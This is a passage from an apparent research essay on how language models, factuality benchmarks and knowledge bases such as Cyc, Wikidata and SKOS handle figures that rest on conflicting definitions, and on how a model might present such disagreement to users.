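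They also found less benefit from predicting the type than Cattan and colleagues had. With their main judge, the share of responses that followed the expected behaviour rose from 87.9 to 91.6 per cent when the prompt included a predicted type, and to 95.3 per cent with the true type. With a second judge, the true type still helped, but the predicted type made no significant difference.

### Telling the user about a conflict

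*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for conflicts between documents, classifies them as factual, temporal or matters of opinion, and describes them in its answer. On 500 queries, most with conflicts planted by another model, it identified the type correctly 74.3 per cent of the time, and opinions were the hardest to recognise. It has no type for complementary information, so it would probably treat counts of eight and 110 planets as a factual conflict. For factual conflicts, it scores each document on criteria such as authority and recency, and bases its answer on the most credible one. The user would learn that the sources conflict, but might conclude that the geologists had miscounted rather than used a different definition.

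Wang and colleagues also tested the system without the part that describes conflicts to the user. The share of correct answers fell only from 71.4 to 70.1 per cent, but a judging model's rating of transparency fell from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5. A developer who measures only correctness would therefore see little reason to tell users about conflicts.

In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "transparency" to mean that people can inspect the scores that help guide the model's answer. Their system scores how closely a retrieved passage matches the query in topic and in facts, and estimates whether the model could answer from memory. It mainly handles conflicts between a passage and what the model learned in training. The researchers trained it to recognise factual contradictions, so it has no obvious way to show that a passage is true under a different definition.

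### Attaching conditions to answers

Another approach is to have the model state when each answer holds. *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a condition as a set of constraints that must be met for an answer to be correct. A condition can be a definition, a date or a place, for example. The benchmark has 200 ambiguous queries, each with 20 Wikipedia passages and a list of entries that give a condition, an answer and the passages that support the answer. GPT-4o drafted the entries and people corrected them.

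Li and colleagues score a response on four things: how well its conditions match the reference, how well its answers match, what share of the reference citations it includes, and how far its number of answers is from the reference number. The table shows the answer scores, from 0 to 1, for three small models.

| Model | No conditions | Conditions found by the model | Reference conditions given |
|---|---|---|---|
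| Qwen2.5 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| GLM4 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Qwen2.5's and Gemma2's scores more than doubled when the models looked for conditions first, and GLM4's nearly doubled. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the reference answers are divided by condition and a sensible answer in another form would match them poorly. The models were also bad at finding conditions, scoring just over 0.3. GPT-4o did better, at roughly 0.45 to 0.5, but it had helped write the reference conditions.

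A condition can also be wrong. In one example, Li and colleagues answer "Who was the king of England in 1688?" with James II until December and William III from then on. William accepted the crown in February 1689, which people at the time dated to 1688 because England's year then began on 25 March. "William III" is therefore correct only by the old calendar, which the example doesn't mention. A reader would have trouble noticing the error because the answer looks more careful than a bare name.

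### Why factuality tests miss these errors

Most tests of factual knowledge leave out questions whose answer depends on a definition. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 questions, each meant to have a "single, indisputable answer" that won't change over time. For example, the question writers had to ask "which city" rather than "where". A second person answered each question independently, and Wei and colleagues kept only the questions for which the two answers matched.

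This procedure removes many disagreements over definitions, but two people who share a default definition will give the same answer without noticing that another definition exists. Some ambiguous questions still got through. After a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3 per cent of the benchmark was faulty. One faulty question was about the distance between two cities and didn't specify whether to drive or fly.

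*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions and applied the rule more strictly. One stage removed questions that were clearly ambiguous, questions whose sources gave more than one distinct answer, and numerical questions whose sources differed by more than 5 per cent. This eliminated 145 of the 1,218 questions left at that point. Some of the sources were no doubt wrong, but the same rule would also remove a question about Jakarta's population, on which sources differ because they define the city differently.

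Other developers have adopted similar rules. One of the tests in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) requires one distinct, correct answer per question, and *IRB* (2026), a method for generating tests automatically, uses human reviewers to check that each answer is unique. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training models, still includes SimpleQA Verified among its evaluations.

If a question with several definitions gets into such a test, the grading can penalise a good answer. Suppose the answer key for the largest city is "Jakarta", and a model answers that Tokyo is largest by countries' own definitions and Jakarta by the UN's common one. Under SimpleQA's original rules, an answer that contradicts the key is incorrect even if the contradiction is hedged. Under the Verified rules, an answer that offers several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted. A grader could easily apply either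 rule to the model's answer, but would give full marks to plain "Jakarta".

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that right-or-wrong grading teaches models to guess. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns none, any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know" or a request for clarification. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines grade this way. The same incentive applies when retrieved documents use different definitions. A model that thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the answer key says "Tokyo" can expect 0.6 points for answering "Tokyo", and may get nothing for explaining both definitions.

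Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with no points for "I don't know". A model whose chance of being right is *p* then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so the model that is 60 per cent sure of "Tokyo" can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points and should reply "I don't know".

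That works well for a birthday the model has forgotten, but not for the largest city, because the model may know both definitions and both populations and be unsure only which definition the evaluator used. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their definition of an error doesn't cover a case where a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones, because that mistake depends on something outside the question and the answer.

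### Scoring an answer under several definitions

There are good reasons for allowing only one answer. Wei and colleagues could grade thousands of short answers quickly, and when they checked 300 of the grades by hand, they disagreed with only two. A fixed key also lets developers compare models released years apart. Allowing several answers would bring back the earlier problem of who decides which definitions count.

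An answer key can contain more than one answer and still be stable. Li and colleagues store the retrieved passages with each query, so later edits to Wikipedia don't affect their key. An evaluator could store each question's accepted definitions in the same way. Stating the definition can even keep an answer correct for longer. For example, Tokyo will always be the largest city in the UN's 2018 tables, even if a future ranking puts another city first.

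Haas and colleagues accept a range of answers to many numerical questions, such as 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. A range works for imprecise measurements but not for different definitions. If the answer key for Jakarta's population in 2025 accepted anything from 12 to 42 million, it would count 25 million as correct, though that is wrong under both of the UN's definitions. The key should list each figure with its definition.

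The grader would also have to read each answer in more detail. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a grader that first records whether a response commits to one answer, offers several without choosing, or gives none. That grader can also accept a true answer that isn't in the key. An evaluator could extend it to match each answer with the definition the model names for it. The table shows how this might work for the planet query, with two definitions in the key.

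| Response | False claims | Definition named? | Definitions covered | Likely grade if the only key is "eight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eight" | 0 | No | 1 of 2 | Correct |
| "Eight, by the astronomers' definition" | 0 | Yes | 1 of 2 | Correct |
| "Eight by the astronomers' definition, about 110 by the geologists'" | 0 | Yes | 2 of 2 | Incorrect or not attempted |
| "About 110, by the astronomers' definition" | 1 | Yes, but the wrong one | 0 of 2 | Incorrect |

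Reporting these measures separately would be better than adding them up, because they detect different faults. The first response needs a qualification, while the last attributes a real figure to the wrong group. Coverage should probably count for less than the other two measures, since a user who needs only the astronomers' count may prefer the second response to the third.

Haas and colleagues give no credit for a list of candidate answers because a model could otherwise benefit from listing guesses. An evaluator can accept several answers without rewarding guesses by requiring a definition with each one and deducting points for each answer that is wrong under its definition. A model that answers "eight or nine or 110" is guessing, but if it attaches a definition to each number, the grader can check each one as a separate claim.

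The evaluator could also ask each question once without naming a definition and once for each definition in the key. "How many planets are there by the International Astronomical Union's definition?" has a single indisputable answer, so it would satisfy SimpleQA's rule. If a model gets all of the specific versions right but answers only "eight" when no definition is named, its facts are right and it has only left out the definition. If it also gets the specific versions wrong, it needs better information about the definitions or the facts.

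## How do ontologies store definitions that disagree?

An answer key with a definition beside each figure is a small database, and people who build large databases have dealt with conflicting definitions for decades. In computing, an ontology is a formal scheme of categories and relations that lets machines store and combine statements. The simplest ontologies give each term a single meaning, which works until someone adds data from a source that defines a term differently.

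The UN puts Jakarta's 2025 population at 12 million under its country-specific definitions of a city and at 41.9 million under its common definition. Suppose an ontology has a relation, population(city, year), and a rule that a city has only one population in any year. If someone enters both figures, a program that follows the rule must infer that 12 million equals 41.9 million. Subtracting 12 million from both sides and dividing by 29.9 million gives 0 = 1, from which the program can prove that any number equals any other. Database managers can avoid this by keeping one figure and rejecting the other, but then they lose a correct number.

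Ontology designers have found three main ways to keep definitions that disagree. If two sources give different figures for Jakarta because they define the city differently, designers can record the assumptions under which each figure is true, record who published each one, or treat Jakarta under each definition as a separate entity.

### Contexts

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing it down. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) describes about a million hand-written rules and facts, such as that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Hardly any are true everywhere. A surgeon can see a patient's heart, and nobody can see a nose in total darkness.

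Cyc's staff at first put everything into one flat "world". By 1989 Cyc had more than 100,000 rules, and according to *The Dimensions of Context-Space* (Lenat, 1998), it had become increasingly difficult to force every new fact and rule into that world. The staff therefore divided the collection into hundreds of contexts, also called microtheories. Cycorp's glossary defines a microtheory as a group of assertions that share a set of assumptions. A microtheory about darkness can include the rule that nobody can see anything, without contradicting rules in other microtheories.

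R. V. Guha, who built most of this mechanism, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, worked out a logic for it. McCarthy, in *Notes on Formalizing Context*, writes ist(c, p) for "the proposition p is true in the context c". In this notation, the figures for Jakarta are:

ist(country-specific, population(Jakarta, 2025) = 12 million)

ist(common, population(Jakarta, 2025) = 41.9 million)

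The rule that a city has one population now applies within each context, so the figures don't conflict.

To reason with a figure, a program enters the figure's context and treats the context's assumptions as true. In the common context, the figures are 41.9 million for Jakarta and 33.4 million for Tokyo, so the program infers that Jakarta is larger. When it leaves, it attaches the context to the conclusion and records ist(common, Jakarta is larger than Tokyo). The same steps in the country-specific context produce ist(country-specific, Tokyo is larger than Jakarta), and the program can store both conclusions.

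This would also have kept the student from calculating that Jakarta was growing by 22 per cent a year, because the two population figures belong to different contexts. A program can't combine them until it has translated them into a shared context, which McCarthy calls lifting. His example is a US Air Force database and a General Electric database that list different prices for the same jet engines, because the prices are based on different assumptions about spare parts and warranties. He proposes a third context in which every price is listed with what it includes, and rules for translating each database's prices into it.

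For Jakarta, the shared context needs a population relation with an extra slot for the boundary. One of the lifting rules would be:

ist(common, population(x, t) = n) ≡ population(x, t, grid cluster) = n

The sign ≡ means that each side is true exactly when the other is. With a similar rule for the country-specific figures, the program derives that 41.9 million people live in the grid cluster and 12 million live inside the national definition's boundary. Both statements can be true in the same context, and anyone who tries to calculate growth from such figures can see that their boundaries differ.

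McCarthy doubted that any language could free a statement from context completely. For instance, a slot for the boundary doesn't distinguish registered residents from everyone who lives in an area, so somebody may later need another slot. He also observed that people leave out many assumptions and rely on the listener to find an interpretation that makes sense. He thought we probably don't want computers to make statements that depend on this, but a language model makes such a statement when it answers "Tokyo".

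The logic is elegant, but Cyc's staff found it hard to use. By 1998 Cyc had thousands of contexts. Lifting took so much computation that Cyc permitted only trivial cases. The staff therefore had little to gain from spelling out a context's assumptions, and Lenat reports that they seldom did. Sometimes Cyc had "if P then Q" in one context and P in another, but couldn't conclude Q in a third because it couldn't import both. It was also hard to decide where a statement belonged. "Jakarta has bad traffic" could go in the context for either boundary, and whoever enters it may never have thought about the choice.

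Lenat proposed describing each context by its position on twelve dimensions, including time, place, culture, topic and level of detail. A program could then work out which assumptions two contexts share without anyone writing a rule for that pair. But the meaning of a word isn't one of the twelve. The two figures for Jakarta have the same time, place and topic, so the difference in meaning, which is the only thing that explains why they disagree, would probably have to go among the miscellaneous assumptions.

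### Statements with sources

Wikidata, the free database that volunteers build alongside Wikipedia, stores conflicting claims with their sources and lets readers decide between them. Denny Vrandečić, who led its early development, wrote in an essay for Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that develops its software, that some questions have no answer everyone accepts, even though people expect a database to return the one true answer. An encyclopedia article can describe the dispute over whether Kosovo is a state, but a database with room for only one answer has to record either that it is or that it isn't. Wikidata therefore collects statements, which it defines as claims that can have references, and allows them to contradict each other. Editors have to show that a source made the claim, but not that the claim is true.

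*WiDiff* (2026) describes the parts of a statement. References point to the sources that support it, qualifiers add context such as a date, and a rank marks it as preferred, normal or deprecated. The table shows how an editor might enter the two figures for Jakarta.

| Part | Older figure | Newer figure |
|---|---|---|
| Item and property | Jakarta, population | Jakarta, population |
| Value | 12 million | 41.9 million |
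| Qualifiers | Point in time: 2025; criterion used: country-specific definition | Point in time: 2025; criterion used: common definition |
| Reference | The UN's 2018 revision | The UN's 2025 revision |
| Rank | Normal | Normal |

This is much easier than writing lifting rules, and an editor can do it without understanding the rest of the database. But the definition is stored in an optional qualifier. The reference alone doesn't help much, because the UN bases the two figures on different definitions. A reader who follows the older reference to the UN's table still has to look for the criteria elsewhere in the report.

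Editors rarely use most of these options. In *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, Falquet and Aljalbout (2026) analysed a January 2025 copy of Wikidata and found that about 20 per cent of its 1.6 billion statements had a qualifier. Qualifiers that limit a statement to a time, a place or a part of its subject accounted for less than 10 per cent of all qualifier uses.

That figure leaves out "criterion used", the qualifier closest to a definition, because Falquet and Aljalbout class it as additional information that doesn't change a statement's meaning. Their own example suggests that it can. Wikidata gives the number of houses in Řepka as 13 in 1980, with the criterion "number of permanently inhabited houses". If Řepka also had a few holiday cottages, "Řepka has 13 houses" would be false without the qualifier.

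Editors can use other qualifiers to record the method behind a figure or the organisation that published it, but the instructions for using them are often unclear. Of the 300 most important qualifiers, only 148 had a description that explicitly covered their use as qualifiers. "Publisher" refers to whoever published the figure when editors attach it to a population, but to the owner of the web page when they attach it to a link.

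Ranks are even less help in understanding a disagreement. Vrandečić intended "preferred" for the most current and widely accepted statements, and "deprecated" for unreliable ones worth keeping on record, such as a well-known misprint about the iron in spinach. *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata Cultural Heritage records*, by Di Pasquale, Pasqual and colleagues, reports that editors in practice use ranks for at least three situations. The fact may have changed, as when a print passes out of copyright. Experts may have changed their minds, as when they attribute a painting to someone else. Or editors may favour one of several correct values, such as a book's original title over a translation. A lower rank for Jakarta's 12 million could therefore mean that the city had grown, that the UN had miscounted or that the editor favoured the newer definition.

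An editor can add a reason for the rank, but usually doesn't. In a sample from across Wikidata, 8,993 of 721,870 deprecated statements had a reason, or just over 1 per cent. For films, recordings and other audio-visual works, the share was 65 per cent. Under 1 per cent of preferred statements had a reason. Editors who explained a deprecation used hundreds of different terms, many of which also appeared under other qualifiers.

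Ranks also affect what a program receives. For simple queries, Wikidata keeps a short version of each accepted statement, with only the item, the property and the value. If an editor marks 41.9 million as preferred, the short version of the other figure disappears. If both have the normal rank, the program gets two populations for Jakarta and no explanation. The full records are still there, but a developer has to know to ask for them. Vrandečić wrote that Wikidata, unlike Wikipedia, can't reconcile conflicting statements in prose, so people who reuse the data are responsible for deciding which sources to trust.

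### Separate concepts and the links between them

The third design gives each definition its own entry. Libraries, museums and statistical offices often use SKOS, the Simple Knowledge Organization System, a standard for publishing lists of concepts on the web. Each concept has a permanent identifier, which keeps its meaning when the concept's label changes. The encyclopedia of ISKO, a society for the study of knowledge organization, gives the example of an identifier whose label changes from "Calcutta" to "Kolkata". The organisation that maintains the identifier decides whether it stands for the city proper, the metropolitan area or the port. SKOS has fields for a concept's definition and for notes on its use and history.

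In SKOS, the two Jakartas could be concepts in two different lists, both with the label "Jakarta". Each concept would have its own identifier, so one could have a population of 12 million and the other 41.9 million without breaking the rule that a city has one population. SKOS has no property for population, so the figures would need one from another vocabulary.

The remaining problem is telling a program that the two are related. The *SKOS Reference*, from the web standards body W3C, defines several kinds of link. The last column shows whether links from A to B and from B to C imply the same kind of link from A to C.

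| Link from A to B | Meaning | Works in a chain? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | People can almost certainly use A and B interchangeably across a wide range of searches | Yes |
| Close match | People can use A and B interchangeably in some searches | No |
| Broad match | B is broader than A | No |
| Narrow match | B is narrower than A | No |

The smaller Jakarta, the capital's official territory, should have a broad match to the larger one, a cluster of adjoining squares. This match is slightly inaccurate, because the official territory includes a chain of small islands in the Java Sea that the cluster presumably leaves out. SKOS has no link for areas that mostly overlap, so an editor has to accept the inaccuracy or write a note.

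Under W3C's rules, two concepts that each closely match a third don't necessarily closely match each other, because small differences add up. One atlas may draw Jakarta's boundary slightly wider than the city government does, another slightly wider than that, and so on out to the edge of the UN's cluster. Each boundary closely matches the next, but the populations within the first and last differ by 30 million people. Exact matches also need care, because they mean that concepts are interchangeable for searching, not for every purpose. Someone looking for books on Jakarta can use either concept, but a population figure for one may be wrong for the other.

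Problems arise when an editor uses a stronger link, owl:sameAs, from the Web Ontology Language. This link means that two identifiers name the same thing, so a program may conclude that everything true of one is true of the other. In W3C's example, the preferred label of a concept is "love" in one list and "adoration" in another. Joining the concepts with owl:sameAs gives each of them both preferred labels, though SKOS allows only one per language. Joining the two Jakartas this way gives each of them both populations, restoring the original contradiction.

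The editors of the two lists can't fully protect themselves, because anyone can publish such a link. Suppose a travel website has a single page for Jakarta and marks it as the same as both concepts. A program that combines all three sources will then infer that the two concepts are the same, even though each list was fine by itself.

### A medical example

Hospitals face this problem because they use different vocabularies for treatment and billing. Doctors record a patient's condition in SNOMED CT, a very detailed set of clinical terms. For insurance claims and statistics, American hospitals need codes from ICD-10-CM, the US version of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The National Library of Medicine's *Mapping SNOMED CT to ICD-10-CM Technical Specifications* (2025) warns that treating a term in one as equivalent to a term in the other is usually inappropriate,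 because the two have different purposes and levels of detail.

The library therefore supplies rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits the patient determines the code. Sleep apnea has one code if it began in the first 28 days of life and another if it began later. Unexplained infertility has one code for women and another for men. If the record doesn't give the patient's sex, the map gives no code and marks the condition as unclassifiable with the available data. Flagging missing data is better than guessing, but most language models failed to do so in the experiments on missing information.

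Some conditions do have a default. Diabetes is coded as type 2 if the type is unspecified, and poisoning by an aspirin-type drug is coded as accidental if the intent is unspecified. Like a language model's defaults, these can be wrong for a particular patient, but someone chose them deliberately and wrote them down, so a coder can look them up and object.

The specification also shows why the people who write the maps can't rely on names. Software that compares words may put eosinophilic peritonitis among the blood disorders, because eosinophils are white blood cells. But SNOMED CT defines it as an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, which belongs in a different chapter.

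These maps take a lot of work to make and are still incomplete. To limit the number of rules, the library doesn't work through every subtype when a term has more than ten. Maps can also lose distinctions that matter. *Adaptation and validation of a coding algorithm for the Charlson Comorbidity Index* describes a map in the other direction that sent two codes for heart and kidney disease, one with heart failure and one without, to the same SNOMED CT term. Researchers looking for patients with heart failure would have included people without it if they used that term, and missed people with it if they left the term out.

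When the people writing a map between coding systems can't resolve a case, they can say so in the map. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT to ICD-10 Map Specification*, which covers the international versions, has one label for terms whose own definition is ambiguous and another for cases where the World Health Organization's guidance is ambiguous. A coder can then see whether the ambiguity is in the term or in the guidance.

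### Should an ontology record usage at all?

Some philosophers think these designs rest on a mistaken assumption. In *Beyond Concepts: Ontology as Reality Representation*, Smith (2004) objects to the common view that an ontology is about concepts, and complains that people who build ontologies rarely define "concept" precisely. On this realist view, an ontology should describe what exists, and it shouldn't create a new category whenever a group uses a word in its own way.

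This approach works rather well for Jakarta. The capital's official territory and the UN's cluster are both real areas, so an ontology can describe each one, give its population and record how the two overlap, without any theory about the concept of Jakarta. Realism also gives designers a reason to reject bad categories. A biological database doesn't need a category of fish that includes whales, even though many sailors used the word that way.

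It is less useful when the facts don't support one boundary over another. The astronomers' and the geologists' definitions of a planet both follow real differences between bodies, so someone still has to decide which difference the word should mark. The EU counts carrots as fruit in jam, and no property of carrots explains why.

A realist could reply that the EU's directive is itself part of reality, so an ontology can record that the directive counts carrots as fruit without classifying them as fruit itself. That seems right, and it removes much of the conflict. If the ontology keeps facts about carrots separate from facts about how institutions use the word "fruit", a jam maker can look up the directive's definition and a botanist can get a description of plants that leaves it out.

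### What to keep with each claim

Cyc's contexts store assumptions, Wikidata's statements store sources, and SKOS stores definitions and the links between them. A language model needs some of each to explain why two figures differ. Six fields would cover most of the cases in the earlier sections: the term, its definition, and the definition's issuing body, purpose, scope and date.

| Field | Older figure | Newer figure |
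|---|---|---|
| Claim | Jakarta has 12 million people | Jakarta has 41.9 million people |
| Term | "City" | "City" |
| Definition | Indonesia's own definition of the city | Adjoining one-kilometre squares with at least 1,500 inhabitants each and 50,000 in total |
| Issuing body | Indonesian authorities | United Nations |
| Purpose | National administration and statistics | Comparing cities in different countries |
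| Scope | Indonesia | All countries |
| Date | Projection made in 2018 for 2025 | Estimate made in 2025 for 2025 |

The issuing body can differ from the publisher. The United Nations published both figures but based the older one on a definition from Indonesia. A record that listed only the publisher would have the same entry for both figures, hiding the difference. The date also has to identify both the year a figure describes and the version of the definition behind it. Both figures describe 2025, so a program that compared only those years couldn't tell them apart.

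The purpose and scope fields matter most when a user has a particular task. For the official planning Jakarta's water supply, they indicate the older figure. In the tomato cases, they would stop a model from citing a ruling about American import duty to answer a question about botany.

With these fields, a program can sort out many conflicts. If two records have the same definition and describe the same year but give different values, as the UN's two figures for Dhaka do, at least one is wrong. If the definitions differ, both values may be right. If only the year differs, the population has probably changed. Sorting conflicts this way would add the type missing from Cattan and colleagues' scheme, but it depends on recognising when two definitions are the same. "At least 1,500 people" and "1,500 or more inhabitants" mean the same thing, so each definition should have its own identifier, as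 concepts do in SKOS.

Someone also has to fill in the fields, and people probably won't complete all six for every claim. Cyc's paid staff seldom wrote out their assumptions, and Wikidata's volunteers seldom give reasons for their ranks. A language model could extract the fields from documents much more cheaply. But the small models that Li and colleagues tested were bad at finding the conditions behind an answer, and a model may invent a plausible definition where the document has none. The model should therefore have to quote the passage that contains the definition, or enter "unknown" if it can't find one. Many customary definitions would stay unknown because nobody has written them down.

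Language models can already look up some of this information. Guha, who built Cyc's contexts, later founded Google's Data Commons, which combines public statistics from many organisations. It can store a source, a date and a measurement method with each figure, and in September 2025 Google released a server that lets language models query it. The measurement method covers only part of the definition field, because it may name a survey without explaining what the survey counted. In October 2025, Wikimedia Deutschland opened the Wikidata Embedding Project, which lets models search Wikidata by meaning as well as by exact words. This makes qualifiers easier to find, but editors haven't added them to most statements.

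## How should a model show the disagreement in its answer?

A database can store every definition of a word, but a chatbot user may want a one-sentence reply. Researchers disagree about how much of a dispute over definitions that reply should include. Some want models to leave the meaning of contested words unsettled, and others want developers to write rules that leave less to interpret. There is also a good case for giving the usual answer.

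### What users lose when a model settles a word

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) object to models silently picking one interpretation of a word that has several legitimate ones. They call this "ambiguity collapse" and say it bypasses the discussion through which people would normally work out the word's meaning. One of their examples is an Iowa school district that had to comply with a law against library books depicting "sex acts". In 2023 it had ChatGPT screen the catalogue instead of having staff review each book. The Bible is a borderline case under such a law, and a yes or no from the model leaves out the passages that make it borderline.

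They describe harms to the process of reasoning, to the answer a user receives, and to the wider stock of meanings that people share. They illustrate the first with an example from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Before rankings of American law schools became dominant, applicants worked out what they wanted from a legal education by reading about schools' missions and visiting campuses. Rankings let them skip that work, and a chatbot can let users do the same with any contested word. Authority to define the word also shifts from judges and legislators, who have to justify their choice in public, to the model's developers, who usually don't.

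A hiring manager who asks a model which applicant is most "qualified" might care about productivity, leadership or getting on with the team. If the model names a candidate based on only one of these without saying so, the manager may mistake a value judgement for an objective assessment.

The harms to shared meaning are harder to observe. If many models adopt the same reading of a word, other readings may fall out of use. People can also misunderstand each other when models give different groups different readings of a word like "equality". Precision can do damage too. The slogan "we are the 99%" united people with quite different grievances because it gave little detail.

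People and institutions settle meanings all the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models are different because they apply their choices on a huge scale, users tend to treat a polished reply as final, and there is usually no procedure for challenging it. The last point seems the strongest, because a one-word reply gives critics no argument to dispute, whereas the tribunal that ruled on Mega Marshmallows published its reasoning.

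Gur-Arieh and colleagues rely mostly on examples and analogies, not measurements, and their evidence is weakest on shared meaning. They see harm both when models agree on a reading and when they disagree, so it is hard to imagine a result that would count against their argument. They would answer that users can't see or contest the choice in either case. That is fair, but it suggests that stating the definition in the answer would remove much of the harm. They also accept that a model often has to choose one interpretation to be useful.

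### Writing rules that leave less to interpret

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) treats divergent readings of developers' rules for their models as a fault to reduce. In Constitutional AI, a method introduced by the AI company Anthropic, a model criticises and revises answers according to a list of written principles, and judges which of two answers follows a principle better. Developers then train a model on the results. If "harm" means physical injury in one judgement and includes hurt feelings in the next, the model gets conflicting training.

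He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. Five open models then judged whether replies from real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the replies. For a rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed on more than 85 per cent of the replies.

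He and colleagues took two remedies from law. The first is to tell the judging models how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no such instruction. The second is to rewrite the rule. One model proposed new wordings, and another applied each wording under 12 interpretive instructions, which stood in for 12 reasonable readers. They measured disagreement with the entropy formula that Farquhar and colleagues use for repeated answers. For a rule about minimising threats to humanity, average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. The average would be about 0.413 if one of the 12 readers disagreed with the rest on every conversation.

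Some of this agreement probably comes from requiring less of the model. One original rule required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revised rule says only that a reply must not "promote or condone" them. A reply about cooking pasta satisfies the revised rule but may not satisfy the original, since it doesn't oppose anything. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but a model that has to condemn torture could behave quite differently from one that only has to avoid praising it.

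Gur-Arieh et al. reply that we should expect models to disagree over "humanity's benefit" because reasonable people do too. They would find it more troubling if all the models agreed, since that would make one moral position look like the only correct reading. He et al. grant that ambiguity sometimes reflects a legitimate trade-off, so the two papers are closer than they first appear. Neither paper separates reasonable disagreement from error, and with five fairly small models there was probably some of both.

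Whether a model should apply one definition or show the disagreement depends on who gets to define the word. A developer who writes a rule can decide what its words mean, and has good reason to make the model apply them consistently, much as customs authorities want two officials to choose the same tariff code for the same product. When a user asks a question, the developer doesn't get to define the user's words, and the user may need to know that people disagree about what they mean.

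Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe how OpenAI uses a model to grade ChatGPT's answers for political bias. The rubric lists faults such as asymmetric coverage and relies on phrases such as "legitimate viewpoints", which political traditions understand differently. Penalising asymmetric coverage makes sense when two sides have comparable arguments, but it could also reward false balance, where a model gives equal space to a widely accepted definition and one that hardly anyone uses.

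### The case for a plain answer

Most conversations work well without anyone defining their terms. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* looked at people working together on a task.

In that 2025 paper, people seldom asked for clarification when language was ambiguous. Most of the ambiguity seemed deliberate, because it saved effort, but the researchers found one situation where the uncertainty caused trouble later.

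Ambiguous questions to chatbots may be rare. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test models. It labelled only 1.87 per cent ambiguous, with "What is a transformer?" as an example. Another 18 per cent lacked essential information, and 19 per cent asked for an opinion. If ordinary questions are like these, a model that always discussed definitions would waste people's time on nearly every one.

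The figure of 1.87 per cent probably misses most definitional disagreements, though, because "What is the world's largest city?" looks like "What is the capital of France?", which was the example of a closed-ended question. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) uses 1,000 questions from a dataset built on real searches. The dataset's labels mark 575 of them as having more than one interpretation. The two figures come from different collections of questions and different tests for "ambiguous", so differing definitions explain part of the gap between 2 and 58 per cent.

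Plain defaults also fail the same people repeatedly. Malaviya and colleagues had a model rate how well GPT-4o's default answers suited different kinds of users. The answers seemed to suit Western, better-off and younger or middle-aged people best. Human ratings agreed only weakly to moderately with the model's, so the result is tentative, but it fits the finding that models tend to apply American law when questions are in English.

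A plain answer is best when every acceptable definition gives the same result, or when one reading is overwhelmingly likely and a mistake would do little harm. The choice is harder when the definitions give different answers and the user hasn't said what the answer is for.

### Five ways to answer one question

Suppose someone asks whether Meta's Llama 4 is open source. Meta, the Open Source Initiative and the EU's AI Act each define the term differently. The table gives five possible replies.

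| Form of answer | Reply | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated choice | "No." | 1 |
| Named definition | "Not by the Open Source Initiative's definition, because the licence restricts who can use the model and for what." | 19 |
| Clarifying question | "Are you asking because of the EU AI Act, or do you want to know what the licence lets you do?" | 21 |
| Result under each definition | "Meta calls it open source. It doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, and its licence doesn't qualify for the EU AI Act's exemption." | 24 |
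| Account of the disagreement | "Meta calls Llama 4 open source, and most people can download it, modify it and build products with it. The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the usual definition for software since 1998, requires a licence that lets anyone use a system for any purpose. Llama 4's licence excludes companies based in the EU and makes the largest companies ask for permission. The EU AI Act spares some open-source developers paperwork, but this licence doesn't qualify. Meta gains goodwill and outside developers from the name, and the Initiative gains authority by defining it." | 93 |

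"No" is defensible, but a reader who has just seen Meta's announcement can't tell whether the model is wrong, Meta is wrong, or the two use different definitions. Naming the definition resolves this in 19 words, and the stated reason lets readers check whether the restriction matters to them. Listing the results takes five more words. Only the full account is as unbearably long as people sometimes say qualified answers are.

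The account suits a journalist, or anyone else who has to decide how to use the term. It is the only reply that shows what each party gains, which matters when a company has a stake in where the boundary is drawn. A programmer who only wants to pick a model would probably skip most of it.

A clarifying question should be about what the user wants to do. Many people who ask whether a model is open source don't know that there are rival definitions, so "Which definition do you mean?" would confuse them. Once the user explains their purpose, the model can choose the definition that fits it, or drop the disputed word and describe the licence.

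If the user could only mean the Initiative's definition or the EU's, asking which one would be pointless, because the answer would be "no" either way. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the general principle that a question has no information value if the reply would not change what the assistant believes, what it is authorised to do, or how good its next actions would be. Here the question is worth considering only because the user may want to know something else, such as whether they can build a product with Llama 4. A small company outside the EU probably can, however the model is classified.

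### When should a model ask?

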